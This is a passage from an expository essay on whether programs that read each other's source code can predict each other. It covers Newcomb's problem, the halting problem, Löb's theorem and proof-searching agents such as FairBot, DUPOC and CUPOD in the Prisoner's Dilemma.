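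Source access doesn't break the last condition, because each agent can have both programs whichever questions we ask. But A also learns from its input what we are asking B, since Q mentions R. If we count this as part of A's setup, then A's setup fixes B's question and the two agents are no longer distinguishable. The theorem then doesn't rule out A and B inferring each other, which they could do by coordinating their answers whenever both get a "yes" question or both get a "no" question.

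That wouldn't help them with Q and R. The proof uses distinguishability only to show that some history combines a "yes" question for one device with a "no" question for the other. Our example starts with that combination, so if A and B both answer, one of them is wrong even when the theorem's conditions don't hold.

The theorem does show that the difficulty isn't limited to programs. Two people, or two machines that observe each other instead of calculating, also can't both infer each other if they are distinguishable. One of them could still infer the other, as B does when it waits for A's answer. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest.

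## Can both agents know each other's programs without contradiction?

Smullyan's version of the recursion theorem guarantees that two programs can each contain the other's text. But game theorists usually make the stronger assumptions that players are rational and that each one knows everything relevant about the game. If that includes the other player's program, it can seem that each player must know what the other will do, which can easily lead to a contradiction.

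### Binmore's machines

Binmore (1987) begins *Modeling Rational Players* by complaining that game theory has at least ten rival notions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be the right one. He thought theorists had to say how players reason before they could choose among these notions. The second part of the paper, Binmore (1988), explores what it takes to model rational players as computing machines.

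In this model, players can begin a game by exchanging their Gödel numbers, whole numbers that encode the text of their programs. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues quote Binmore's reason for wanting players to examine each other in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. He compares a player who assumes that everyone else reasons the same way to the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had too. Binmore thought that rational players should be able to exploit bad play, so they have to cope with whatever program they meet.

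Binmore called perfect rationality "an unattainable ideal" because he thought that a machine couldn't both predict its opponents perfectly and play against them.

Whether any machine can always make the best move actually depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A machine that always defects therefore makes the best reply to every move, and doesn't need to predict anything. (This treats the opponent's move as given. If the opponent's program responds to the machine's text, a different machine might have got a better result.)

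The answer can also depend on what happens when a machine never moves. Take Matching Pennies, where A wins if the two choices match and B wins if they differ, and suppose the rules count silence as "heads". A can then use the program that runs B and copies the result:

- If B prints "heads" or "tails", A prints the same and wins.
- If B never answers, A never answers either. Both count as heads, and A wins again.

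So A has a program that beats every possible B. If the rules counted B's failure to answer as "tails" instead, B could always win by running A and reversing the result. In both cases, the winning machine always makes the best move, even though in some games it never reaches a prediction of its opponent's move.

However, the halting problem means no program could referee this game for every pair of players. If the referee used a clock instead, B could exploit it by printing "tails" just before time ran out, while A was still simulating B.

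### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have had a similar argument about a puzzle that William Newcomb devised in 1960. A being that is very good at predicting people sets two boxes in front of you. One is glass and contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor put the million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted you would take both. It has already made its prediction, and nobody can change the contents now.

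People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand, which seems a good reason to take one. But the million is either there or not, and in both cases you get $1,000 more by taking both. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who made the problem famous, found that people divided almost evenly, and that many thought "that the opposing half is just being silly". Gregory Benford, who worked with Newcomb and co-wrote *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), recalls that Newcomb would just have taken the closed box, asking why anyone would fight a God-like being.

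*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) lists among the uncontroversial clarifications of the problem that the predictor doesn't have to see the future. The paper also requires that you have ample time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes. If you did all your thinking beforehand, it might influence the prediction, and there would be less to disagree about. The paper therefore rejects a proposal to predict choices from brain signals that appear 350 to 400 milliseconds before people are aware of deciding.

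But an agent with time to think can also work out what the predictor did. Suppose you are a program that runs the predictor on your own text and does the opposite of what it predicts. You are then a contrarian, and the predictor is wrong about you. The title of a forum discussion states the objection: *Newcomb's paradox assumes the halting problem is decidable*. If no program can predict every chooser, the objection goes, the predictor can't exist and there is no puzzle to solve.

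### Could the predictor exist anyway?

Most versions of the story give the predictor far more computing power than the chooser, so the chooser can't run the predictor's program. This is a reasonable assumption for human choosers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a reliable predictor would need a simulation of you detailed enough to amount to another copy of you. To calculate its prediction and then do the opposite, you would have to simulate, in your head, a machine that contains a copy of you.

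This reply fails if you can learn the prediction more easily. In the *transparent* version of Newcomb's problem, you can see into both boxes. You can then resolve to take both boxes if the second contains the million and only the second if it is empty, and no predictor can be right about you if you stick to this. So the standard problem depends on the second box being closed as well as on the predictor being powerful.

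A better reply is that the predictor only has to be right about the chooser in front of it. As with Peter's choice between tea and coffee, only one of the four ways to respond to a prediction causes trouble:

| Chooser's rule | Which prediction comes true? | What the chooser gets |
|---|---|---|
| take one box, whatever the prediction | "one" | $1,000,000 if the prediction is right |
| take both, whatever the prediction | "both" | $1,000 if the prediction is right |
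| do what the predictor predicted | either | $1,000,000 after "one", $1,000 after "both" |
| do the opposite | neither | $1,001,000 after "one", nothing after "both" |

The halting problem rules out a program that predicts every chooser, but choosers in the first two rows may be very easy to predict. Defying the predictor isn't always profitable. If the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't find a prediction that would come true, the contrarian takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

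What about a chooser that never decides? Slimepriestess (2022), in *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states*, imagines an agent called Marion who takes both boxes if she predicts that the closed box is full, and only the closed box if she predicts that it is empty. The predictor fills the box if it predicts that she will take only that one. Write *m* for "Marion takes both boxes" and *f* for "the predictor fills the closed box". Then

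*m* = *f*, *f* = not-*m*.

In these equations, A copies B's answer and B reverses A's. If Marion and the predictor run each other's programs, neither will ever finish.

One commenter replied that Newcomb's problem assumes you are predictable, so if you can foil the predictor, "the whole setup melts away". We can also say that Marion hasn't met the terms of the problem, because she has to take something. A participant in the halting discussion suggested giving the chooser an hour to decide and no money after that. The predictor then needs only enough computing time to follow an hour of the chooser's thinking.

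Slimepriestess's own solution adds a third rule, under which Marion takes only the closed box if her reasoning would never end. Another commenter objected that no program can always tell whether it is in an endless loop, although a timer can approximate this. With timers, the outcome depends on who gives up first. If Marion does, the predictor can simulate her until she gives up and takes only the closed box, so it fills that box. If the predictor gives up first and leaves the box empty, Marion sees this and follows her second rule, taking only the empty box, so having more computing time costs her a million dollars.

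### Does the prediction have to be perfect?

The halting objection also loses much of its force if the predictor can make mistakes. Suppose it is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. The average payoffs are

one box: 1,000,000 × *p*

both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*).

If *p* is 75 percent, taking one box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000. The two options are equal when *p* is 50.05 percent, as a commenter on the forum post *Is Omega Impossible?* calculated ("Omega" is a common name for the predictor). Another commenter reported predicting people's answers to such problems slightly better than chance, so a weak predictor of this kind already exists.

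These averages don't settle which choice is rational. People who take both boxes argue that the averages are the wrong basis for choosing, because your choice can't affect what is already in the box, however accurate the predictor is. It also matters where the accuracy comes from. If Omega asks people what they will do and believes them, it may beat chance because some people are honest, but then the best plan is to promise to take one box and then take both.

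If the programs are deterministic, an accuracy of 50.05 percent can only be an average over many choosers, because a predictor is either right or wrong about each one. It is always wrong about a chooser that runs the predictor's program and does the opposite of what it predicts. An imperfect predictor is therefore enough to set up Newcomb's problem for a population of choosers, but not for each chooser individually.

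### When the stronger agent does worse

Marion's case resembles a problem that decision theorists call *agent simulates predictor*, in which the predictor can do only a limited amount of computing and the chooser can do enough to simulate it completely.

Suppose the chooser uses this advantage in the obvious way. It runs the predictor, finds out whether the closed box is full, and then takes whatever pays most:

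1. If the box is full, both boxes are worth $1,001,000 and the closed one alone $1,000,000, so the chooser takes both.
2. If the box is empty, both are worth $1,000 and the closed one alone nothing, so the chooser takes both.
3. The predictor can't run this long calculation, but it has the chooser's text and can see that both cases end in the same way.
4. It therefore predicts "both" and leaves the closed box empty, and the chooser gets $1,000.

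A much simpler program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. So does a powerful chooser that takes one box without checking, if the predictor can tell from the chooser's text that it will do so. If the chooser thinks for a million steps before taking one box, a predictor that can follow only a thousand may leave the box empty to be safe. A commenter on another forum post says the stronger agent has to avoid "any sudden movements in its thoughts" so that the weaker one can predict it.

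Defenders of taking both boxes can reply that the chooser didn't make a mistake. The box was already empty by the time it ran the predictor, and taking both gained it $1,000. It was at a disadvantage because it was the kind of program that takes both boxes, and whether that makes its choice irrational is the original dispute about Newcomb's problem.

The example shows that mutual prediction is possible even between agents with very different amounts of computing power. Each agent reads the other's program, so the chooser knows exactly what the predictor did, and the predictor knows exactly what the chooser will do.

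### Rock, paper, scissors

*Diagonalization: A (slightly) more rigorous model of paranoia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that two agents can't both know each other's programs without contradiction when they are trying to exploit each other. Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors can predict each other perfectly. The first predicts that the second will play rock, so it plays paper. But the second predicts paper, so it plays scissors. The first player's prediction was therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it was perfect.

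In an earlier version of the argument, the post's author, Habryka, claimed that if one agent can predict another, the other can't predict it in return, because this would lead to an infinite regress. A commenter replied that agents can reason about each other, and about each other's predictions, without any regress, and that a problem arises only if one of them acts contrary to what the other would predict. The commenter gave the example of a Python program that prints a Java program, which prints the original Python program. Neither has to be "bigger" to contain the other. Habryka then changed the proof, and now claims only that the two agents can't both predict perfectly *and* act on their predictions to win.

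This is right for rock, paper, scissors, and Matching Pennies shows why in fewer steps. The contradiction needs five assumptions:

1. Both programs stop with an answer.
2. A correctly predicts B.
3. B correctly predicts A.
4. A plays the winning reply to its prediction.
5. B plays the winning reply to its prediction.

Assumptions 2 and 4 make the two choices the same, and 3 and 5 make them different. So for any two programs, at least one assumption is false, but which one depends on the programs:

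| A's program | B's program | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| runs B and copies | runs A and reverses | neither program answers |
| predicts that B will print "heads", so prints "heads" | runs A and reverses | A's prediction is wrong |
| prints "heads", then runs B and records what B prints | runs A until it prints something, and reverses that | A doesn't play the winning reply |

In the last row, both agents predict correctly. B prints "tails" because A prints "heads", and A's recorded prediction is "tails", but A has already moved. A can know exactly how it will lose, but moving later wouldn't have helped, since B's program waits for A's choice and reverses it.

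The five assumptions don't include access to source code, so two players who could predict each other perfectly by telepathy, and who both always acted on their predictions to win, would run into the same contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the assumption that a player with the opponent's source code can work out what the opponent will choose. That is the right assumption to give up if both players must answer and must play to win, as they usually do in game theory. The last row of the table shows the alternative of keeping both predictions and giving up A's winning reply.

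In other games, all five assumptions can be true together. If each player correctly predicts the other and makes the best reply, their moves form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither player could do better by changing only their own move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect can predict each other perfectly, and each makes the best reply to the other. Mutual prediction conflicts with rational play in games like Matching Pennies and rock, paper, scissors, which have no Nash equilibrium unless the players can choose at random.

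*On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (2020) uses a similar conflict to prove Turing's theorem. No program can win against every opponent in a competitive game, and a halting test would let us write such a program. To check this with Matching Pennies, suppose each player first tests whether the other will answer. If so, it runs the other and plays the winning reply. Otherwise, it prints "heads". Since the test always stops, both players always answer, so each runs the other and wins. They can't both win, so there is no such test.

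### Would each agent have to prove itself consistent?

A different argument against mutual knowledge relies on Gödel. JBlack, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses two agents that follow logical decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. JBlack argues that two such agents can't both have perfect knowledge of each other's source code:

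1. Perfect knowledge of B's code includes the knowledge that B reasons consistently, so A can verify this. In the same way, B can verify that A reasons consistently.
2. A can run B on A's own text, and watch B verify that A is consistent.
3. A has then verified its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

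The third step is sound, even though B could be consistent and still prove something false. If A's reasoning led to a contradiction, some finite calculation would reveal it, and B could carry out that calculation to prove A inconsistent. B would then have proved both that A is consistent and that it isn't. So if A can prove that B never contradicts itself, and that B proves A consistent, A can conclude that it is itself consistent. JBlack is therefore right that two consistent systems of this kind can't each prove the other consistent.

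The weak point is the first step, because having B's text doesn't give A a proof that B is consistent. For example, two copies of the same theorem-proving program can each have the other's text and check that it matches their own. Neither can prove the other consistent, since that would mean proving its own consistency, but no contradiction follows. Gödel's theorem is about systems that can fully describe their own axioms and rules but still can't prove that they are consistent.

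A and B also don't need such a proof to use each other's texts. A can run B and copy the result without proving anything about B's reasoning. The programs that LaVictoire and colleagues study search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. They act on any proof they find, without checking whether the axioms are consistent. People who trust Peano Arithmetic can conclude that these programs won't act on a false result, but the programs don't have to prove this themselves.

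One example is DefectBot, a program whose only instruction is to defect. Peano Arithmetic easily proves that DefectBot defects, but it can't prove that it contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that even one statement has no proof would show that the system is consistent, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An agent that reasons in Peano Arithmetic can therefore know that DefectBot defects and still be unable to rule out that it will also prove that DefectBot cooperates.

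JBlack accepts that we could imagine perfectly rational agents, but says that "they cannot be described by any algorithm". If so, these agents have no source code to exchange, and the argument doesn't apply to programs like A and B.

### Knowing a program and knowing what follows from it

Binmore's conclusion and JBlack's argument depend on what counts as "knowing" a program. Source access gives A the text of the other agent's program. A being that also knew everything that follows from the text would be *logically omniscient*. It would know, without any work, whether each program stops, what it prints, and whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

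In standard decision theory, as Fallenstein and colleagues describe it, an ideal reasoner may be unsure which possible world is real, but can work out exactly what each action would lead to in any given world. If a world's description includes the source code of everyone in it, the reasoner must be able to work out what all those programs do.

The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* argues that no program can be rational if a rational agent always chooses the best option. Suppose we offer such an agent a choice between "yes" and "no", with a higher payoff for the correct answer to some question. The agent would always answer correctly, so it could tell us whether any given program halts, which no program can do in every case. The conclusion follows from this definition, but the definition is stricter than what we usually mean by "rational". We don't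 usually call a person irrational for failing to find the prime factors of a huge number, even with money at stake.

Even when a player has the opponent's program and a best reply to it exists, there may be no program that can play that reply. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, study games that the same players repeat, with later payoffs counting for less. If players may use only simple machines with a fixed, finite memory, each machine has a best reply that is also such a machine, although finding it may take a more powerful program. Nachbar and Zame asked whether letting players use any program would remove this mismatch. It doesn't, because some programs have no best reply that a program can carry out.

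Source access can also be a matter of degree. In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a list of probabilities for which program its opponent might be. With full transparency, the list gives the actual opponent a probability of 100 percent, and with no transparency, the list is the same whoever the opponent is. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. The probabilities only cover which program the opponent is, so even at 100 percent, an agent has to work out what that program will do.

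So A and B can know each other's programs without contradiction, and for many pairs they can also know each other's answers. But even logical omniscience wouldn't let them both answer Q and R correctly, just as unlimited computing power didn't help the predictor that had to announce its prediction to the box with two lights.

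## What do the agents answer if they reason by proof?

When A and B run each other, neither ever answers. We worked this out in a few lines, without running either of them, by reasoning about how many steps each would take. Similarly, a program can search for a proof of what the other agent will answer instead of running that agent.

An agent that searches for proofs needs a formal system, such as Peano Arithmetic, in which a proof is a string of characters that a simple program can check line by line. Peano Arithmetic is about whole numbers, but we can encode program texts as numbers, so it can also express statements such as "B answers yes". The agent can check whether each string up to some length limit proves the statement. There are finitely many such strings, so the search always stops, even if the statement is about another agent that is also searching for proofs.

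*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* studies two agents of this kind in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Their answers can depend on the limit on proof length. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving that the program will defect takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

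### A puzzle from 2010

The result is harder to predict when the statement is about the search itself. In 2010 the forum post *ai cooperation in practice* asked what a program would return if it had its own text and searched all proofs up to some enormous length. If the program finds a proof that it returns 1, it returns 1. Otherwise it returns 0.

Both answers seem possible. If there is a proof that the program returns 1, the program finds it and returns 1. If there is no such proof, it returns 0, which is also consistent. The post offers a tentative proof that the program returns 1, though its author had been studying the subject for only four days.

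The post also has a version with two programs that can read each other's texts. Each returns 1 if it finds a proof that they both return the same value, and 0 otherwise. They may use different formal systems and limits on proof length. The author argued that both return 1 in this version too.

Several commenters confused what is true with what a program can prove. One imagined that A's search has failed and A is about to return 0. The commenter argued that B can't return 1, because B would then have proved something false. So B must also return 0, the two agree, and A may as well return 1. But this assumes that B's formal system proves only true statements. We may believe that, but A has no proof of it. The commenter's change would also make A return 1 against every opponent.

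### Löb's theorem

The author's solution uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "Peano Arithmetic proves φ". This is also a statement that Peano Arithmetic can express, because proofs are texts and we can encode them as numbers. Löb's theorem says:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The arrow means "if … then", so □φ → φ means that φ is true if Peano Arithmetic proves it. People who trust Peano Arithmetic believe this about every φ. But according to the theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ. For example, if φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove 0 = 1, and so is consistent. If Peano Arithmetic proved its own consistency, it would therefore also prove 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

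To prove Löb's theorem, we use a sentence Ψ that says "If Peano Arithmetic proves this sentence, then φ." Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can use its own text. Now suppose that Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of Ψ. Then there is also a proof of what Ψ says, which is □Ψ → φ.
2. Checking the proof of Ψ gives a proof of □Ψ.
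3. Together, these two proofs give a proof of φ.
4. Since □φ → φ, it follows that φ is true.
5. So if there is a proof of Ψ, then φ is true. This is exactly what Ψ says, so we have proved Ψ.
6. Since there is now a proof of Ψ, φ is true.

In the puzzle, φ is "the program returns 1". Anyone who reads the program can see that if a short enough proof of φ exists, the program finds it and returns 1. This has the form □φ → φ, apart from the length limit. The author's longer write-up repeats the proof in twelve steps, with a limit on the length of each proof, to show that the result still holds if the search is large enough.

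### Two agents that wait for each other's proof

Suppose each agent is asked whether the other answers yes, and each answers yes if it finds a proof that the other does, and no otherwise. Both then answer yes, whereas if they ran each other and copied the result, neither would ever answer.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls such an agent FairBot, and credits the result to Vladimir Slepnev. Let *a* stand for "A answers yes" and *b* for "B answers yes". The proof has five steps:

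1. If there is a proof of *b*, A finds it and answers yes, so □*b* → *a*.
2. In the same way, □*a* → *b*.
3. If there is a proof of "*a* and *b*", there is a proof of each part, so by steps 1 and 2 both *a* and *b* are true.
4. Peano Arithmetic can work all this out from the two texts, so it proves □(*a* and *b*) → (*a* and *b*).
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves "*a* and *b*".

Few people expect this result. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots do. All of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. In later talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 percent guessed wrong, even after five minutes of discussion. Most thought that A would need a proof that B has a proof that A has a proof, and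 so on, which would exceed any finite limit. But a proof about two searches doesn't have to follow them step by step. Ψ refers to itself, so the proof can handle the whole regress at once.

Critch also proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which makes the result apply to programs that always stop. The two agents may have different limits, and both answer yes as long as both limits are above some threshold.

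Two CUPODs with a large enough limit both defect, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates unless it has proof of defection. The proof is the same as for two DUPOCs, with the two moves swapped. So the agents' rules can favour yes/yes or no/no, even though the wording of two "yes" questions doesn't. If both agents need a proof before they will give a particular answer, yes or no, they both give that answer.

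The 2022 paper left open what happens when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD with the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, in a formal system that treats the two moves alike. In such a system, swapping the names of the moves in any proof gives another proof of the same length. Swapping them in DUPOC's text gives CUPOD's text, so the two agents must make opposite moves. DUPOC must be the one that defects, because to cooperate with an opponent that defects, it would first have to prove the false statement that its opponent cooperates.

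If we read "cooperate" as yes and "defect" as no, DUPOC and CUPOD are both wrong about each other here, because each predicts that the other will make the same move as itself and the moves differ. So proof search can make both agents answer wrongly even when both could have answered correctly.

### Solving Q and R

For Q and R, the natural rules are:

- A answers yes if there is a proof that B answers yes, and otherwise no.
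- B answers yes if there is a proof that A answers no, and otherwise no.

A is FairBot under another name, and B is an odd agent that cooperates only with proven defectors. As equations, where ↔ means "exactly if" and ¬ means "not", the rules are

*a* ↔ □*b*, *b* ↔ □¬*a*.

Let's first ignore limits on proof length. A program that searched without a limit would never reach the word "otherwise", because it could always try a longer proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* therefore treats its agents as formulas of arithmetic, which are true or false depending on whether the proofs exist, and calls them *modal agents*. When two modal agents meet, the equations for their answers always have a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent, because each agent responds to what is provable about the other's answer. If the agents responded directly to each other's answers, the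 equations could be *a* ↔ *b* and *b* ↔ ¬*a*, which no pair of yes-or-no answers satisfies.

The paper doesn't discuss Q and R, but its method also works for them. We calculate the answers at a series of levels. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each higher level, a statement counts as provable if it is true at all the lower levels.

| Level | Does A answer yes? | Does B answer yes? |
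|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes: everything is provable | Yes: everything is provable |
| 1 | Yes: B answers yes at level 0 | No: A answers yes at level 0 |
| 2 | No: B answers no at level 1 | No: A answers yes at level 0 |
| 3 and above | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |

Level 0 represents the possibility that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, and therefore proves everything. Level 1 represents the possibility that it is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. Higher levels represent subtler failures of the same kind. Peano Arithmetic can't rule these possibilities out, so they affect what it can prove. But if it is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, none of these possibilities holds, and the agents' actual answers are the ones the table settles on.

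We can also write the solution as a formula. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ is true only at level 0, like *b*, and □□⊥ is true only at levels 0 and 1, like *a*. So

*a* ↔ □□⊥, *b* ↔ □⊥.

B answers yes exactly if Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, and A answers yes exactly if Peano Arithmetic proves that it is inconsistent. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, neither condition holds, so both agents answer no. A's answer is right because B doesn't answer yes, but B's answer is wrong because A does answer no.

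Reasoning by proof therefore avoids the regress that kept the agents from answering when they ran each other's programs, but it can't make both agents right, because whatever they answer to Q and R, exactly one of the two answers is wrong.

We can check the result without using levels:

- Suppose that A answers yes. Then there is a proof that B answers yes, so B does answer yes. B must then have a proof that A answers no, so A does answer no, which is a contradiction.
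- Suppose that B answers yes. Then there is a proof that A answers no, so A does answer no. But anyone can check that proof and conclude that B answers yes. Peano Arithmetic can do this too, so there is a proof that B answers yes, and A answers yes. This is also a contradiction.

### Why B can't prove the truth about A

We just worked out in a few lines that A answers no. Why can't B, which has the text of both programs, prove the same thing and answer correctly?

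We assumed that Peano Arithmetic is sound, and B can't prove that. A answers yes exactly if Peano Arithmetic proves its own inconsistency, so to prove that A answers no, B would have to prove that Peano Arithmetic *doesn't* prove its own inconsistency. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this, because if it proved that even one statement has no proof, it would prove its own consistency, as we saw with DefectBot.

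PA is Peano Arithmetic, PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, and PA+2 is PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent. PA+2 proves that the original A answers no when facing the original B, but this doesn't establish that stronger axioms are all B needs.

But making B search for proofs in PA+2 also changes the program that A reads. The same calculation now gives *a* ↔ □□□□⊥ and *b* ↔ □□□⊥. To prove that A answers no, B would have to rule out a PA proof that PA+2 is inconsistent, which PA+2 can't do. If we strengthen B again, the same problem comes back one level higher, so both agents still answer no and B is still wrong.

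A is right, but it hasn't proved anything about B. It answers no because its search failed, and "no" happens to be its default. An agent with "yes" as its default would answer no only if it found a proof that "no" was correct. There are four combinations of defaults, and if PA is sound, both searches fail in all of them:

| A's default | B's default | Answers (A, B) | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
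| no | no | no, no | A |
| yes | no | yes, no | B |
| no | yes | no, yes | B |
| yes | yes | yes, yes | A |

As with equal time limits, only a programmer's choice of default determines which agent is right.

### Limits on proof length

Real programs need a limit on their search, so suppose A checks proofs of up to *m* characters and B checks proofs of up to *n*. Both now always stop, and both again answer "no" by default.

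The first half of our check still works. If A answered yes, it would have a correct proof that B answers yes. B would then answer yes, which would require a correct proof that A answers no. This is a contradiction, so A answers no, whatever the limits are. B's answer depends on whether some proof that A answers no is short enough for B to find.

If B's limit is far larger than A's, B can find such a proof. There are only finitely many strings of up to *m* characters, and none of them proves that B answers yes, so there is certainly a proof that goes through them one at a time and shows what is wrong with each. It would be very long. With an alphabet of 100 symbols and a limit of 1,000 characters for A, it would have to rule out more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings. A cleverer proof might be much shorter. If B's limit is large enough for the long proof, B answers yes and is right, and A is wrong. A can't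 do the same, because any proof that B answers yes is too long for A to find.

If A's limit is far larger than B's, the second half of our check works too. If B found a proof that A answers no, A could find a proof that B answers yes, consisting of B's proof and a demonstration that it is valid. A would then answer yes, which we have already ruled out. So B finds no such proof and answers no, and A's answer is correct.

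How much longer A's limit must be than B's depends on how the length of such a demonstration grows with the length of the proof it checks. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* assumes that the two lengths are proportional. Duclaux and colleagues don't need this assumption for their own formal system, because they prove that the demonstration's length grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the proof's length. If B's limit is 1,000 characters, this bound is roughly 10⁴⁸ characters, ignoring constant factors, which is still far less than 10²⁰⁰⁰.

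| Limits | A answers | B answers | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's is far larger | no | no | A |
| B's is far larger | no | yes | B |
| equal and large | no | not known | depends on B |

So the longer limit helps the agent that has it, whereas the stronger agent did worse in the problem where an agent simulates its predictor.

With equal limits, B needs a proof of at most *k* characters that A's search through all proofs of up to *k* characters fails. A search can fail without such a proof existing. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a contrarian program that searches for a proof, of up to *k* characters, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So it defects, but there is no proof of *k* characters or fewer that it does. If we could always prove within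 *k* characters that a failed search had failed, we could also prove within *k* characters that this program defects.

For Q and R, a proof that A's search fails would also show that the formal system has no contradiction shorter than about *k* characters. If it had one, A could use it to prove anything, including that B answers yes. For each *k*, the system can prove that it has no contradiction that short, because there are only finitely many strings to check. But nobody knows whether it can do so in about *k* characters. Duclaux and colleagues found that the results of several matches in the Prisoner's Dilemma depend on the same open question. R still has a definite answer, because for any particular limit B either finds a proof or doesn't.

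### Do results about unlimited proofs apply to real programs?

If the agents' proof searches are unlimited, both agents answer no. If the searches are limited, both still answer no when A's limit is far larger than B's, but not when B's is far larger than A's. In the latter case, B can check every proof that A might find, which is impossible when A's search is infinite because a finite proof can't cover infinitely many cases. So we can't assume that agents with very large limits behave like unlimited ones.

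Researchers have disagreed about how serious this problem is. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* said that all its tools have equally useful versions for proofs of limited length, and that its theorems would still hold with the right parameters. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch and his co-authors called this a promising line of research, but thought it unclear whether existing logic could provide versions of every modal agent that use proofs of limited length.

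PrudentBot is designed to cooperate with FairBot and with copies of itself but to defect against programs that always cooperate. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent also searches for proofs, proving the second condition requires proving that the opponent's search would fail. The unlimited PrudentBot therefore uses ordinary PA for the first condition and PA+1 for the second.

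Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length. Its move against a copy with the same limit depends on the open question about short consistency proofs. Both copies cooperate, as in the unlimited version, if the proof they need fits within the limit, and otherwise both defect. FairBot's cooperation with itself carries over to the limited version much more easily, because it depends on a search that succeeds, and verifying a successful search takes little computation.

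Informal reasoning about these agents is also unreliable. The 2022 paper describes an agent called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Given a large enough limit on its proof search, DIMCID defects against every opponent, but the paper's answer to an easy exercise is that DIMCID and a program that always cooperates would both cooperate. A logical "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", and this would make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that DIMCID defects therefore exists.

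Duclaux and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check this result and the others in their paper. That rules out errors in the reasoning, but the results are about one formal system and one way of measuring proof length.

### Does the answer depend on the formal system?

Without limits on proof length, any two sound systems that can check finite computations give the same answers to Q and R, because our argument without levels used only those two properties of Peano Arithmetic. With limits, the choice of system matters more, because it affects how long proofs are. If a system needed a billion characters to write "B answers yes", A's search would fail at any smaller limit, whatever B did.

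An unsound system can change the answers even without limits. Suppose that A searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, while B still searches in ordinary Peano Arithmetic. The added axiom is false, but it doesn't produce a contradiction. In A's system, it follows that Peano Arithmetic proves everything, including that A answers no, and that B will find that proof and answer yes. So A answers yes. B doesn't actually find such a proof, because A doesn't answer no, so B answers no, which makes A's answer wrong and B's right.

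Two FairBots are less sensitive to this. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that they still cooperate if one uses A's strange system and the other uses PA+1, even though the two systems contradict each other. They cooperate whenever both systems can prove everything provable in some common system where Löb's argument works.

### How long would the search take?

Going through every string to find a proof is far too slow. The 2010 puzzle's author guessed that the proof it needs would have a length of about 10,000. A commenter roughly estimated that an exhaustive search could reach a length of about 50 on a home computer, 100 with a worldwide computing project, and 500 on a computer the size of the universe. A person, or a program with good heuristics, can find much longer proofs.

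Agents could also try likely proofs first. If two DUPOCs start with the proof that they both cooperate, they can finish in a fraction of a second. The search order doesn't affect the result, because Löb's argument depends only on which proofs are within the limit. However, the limit still has to be large enough for the theorem to apply, and nobody has calculated how large that is for a standard system. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* listed finding an explicit threshold for two FairBots as an open problem.

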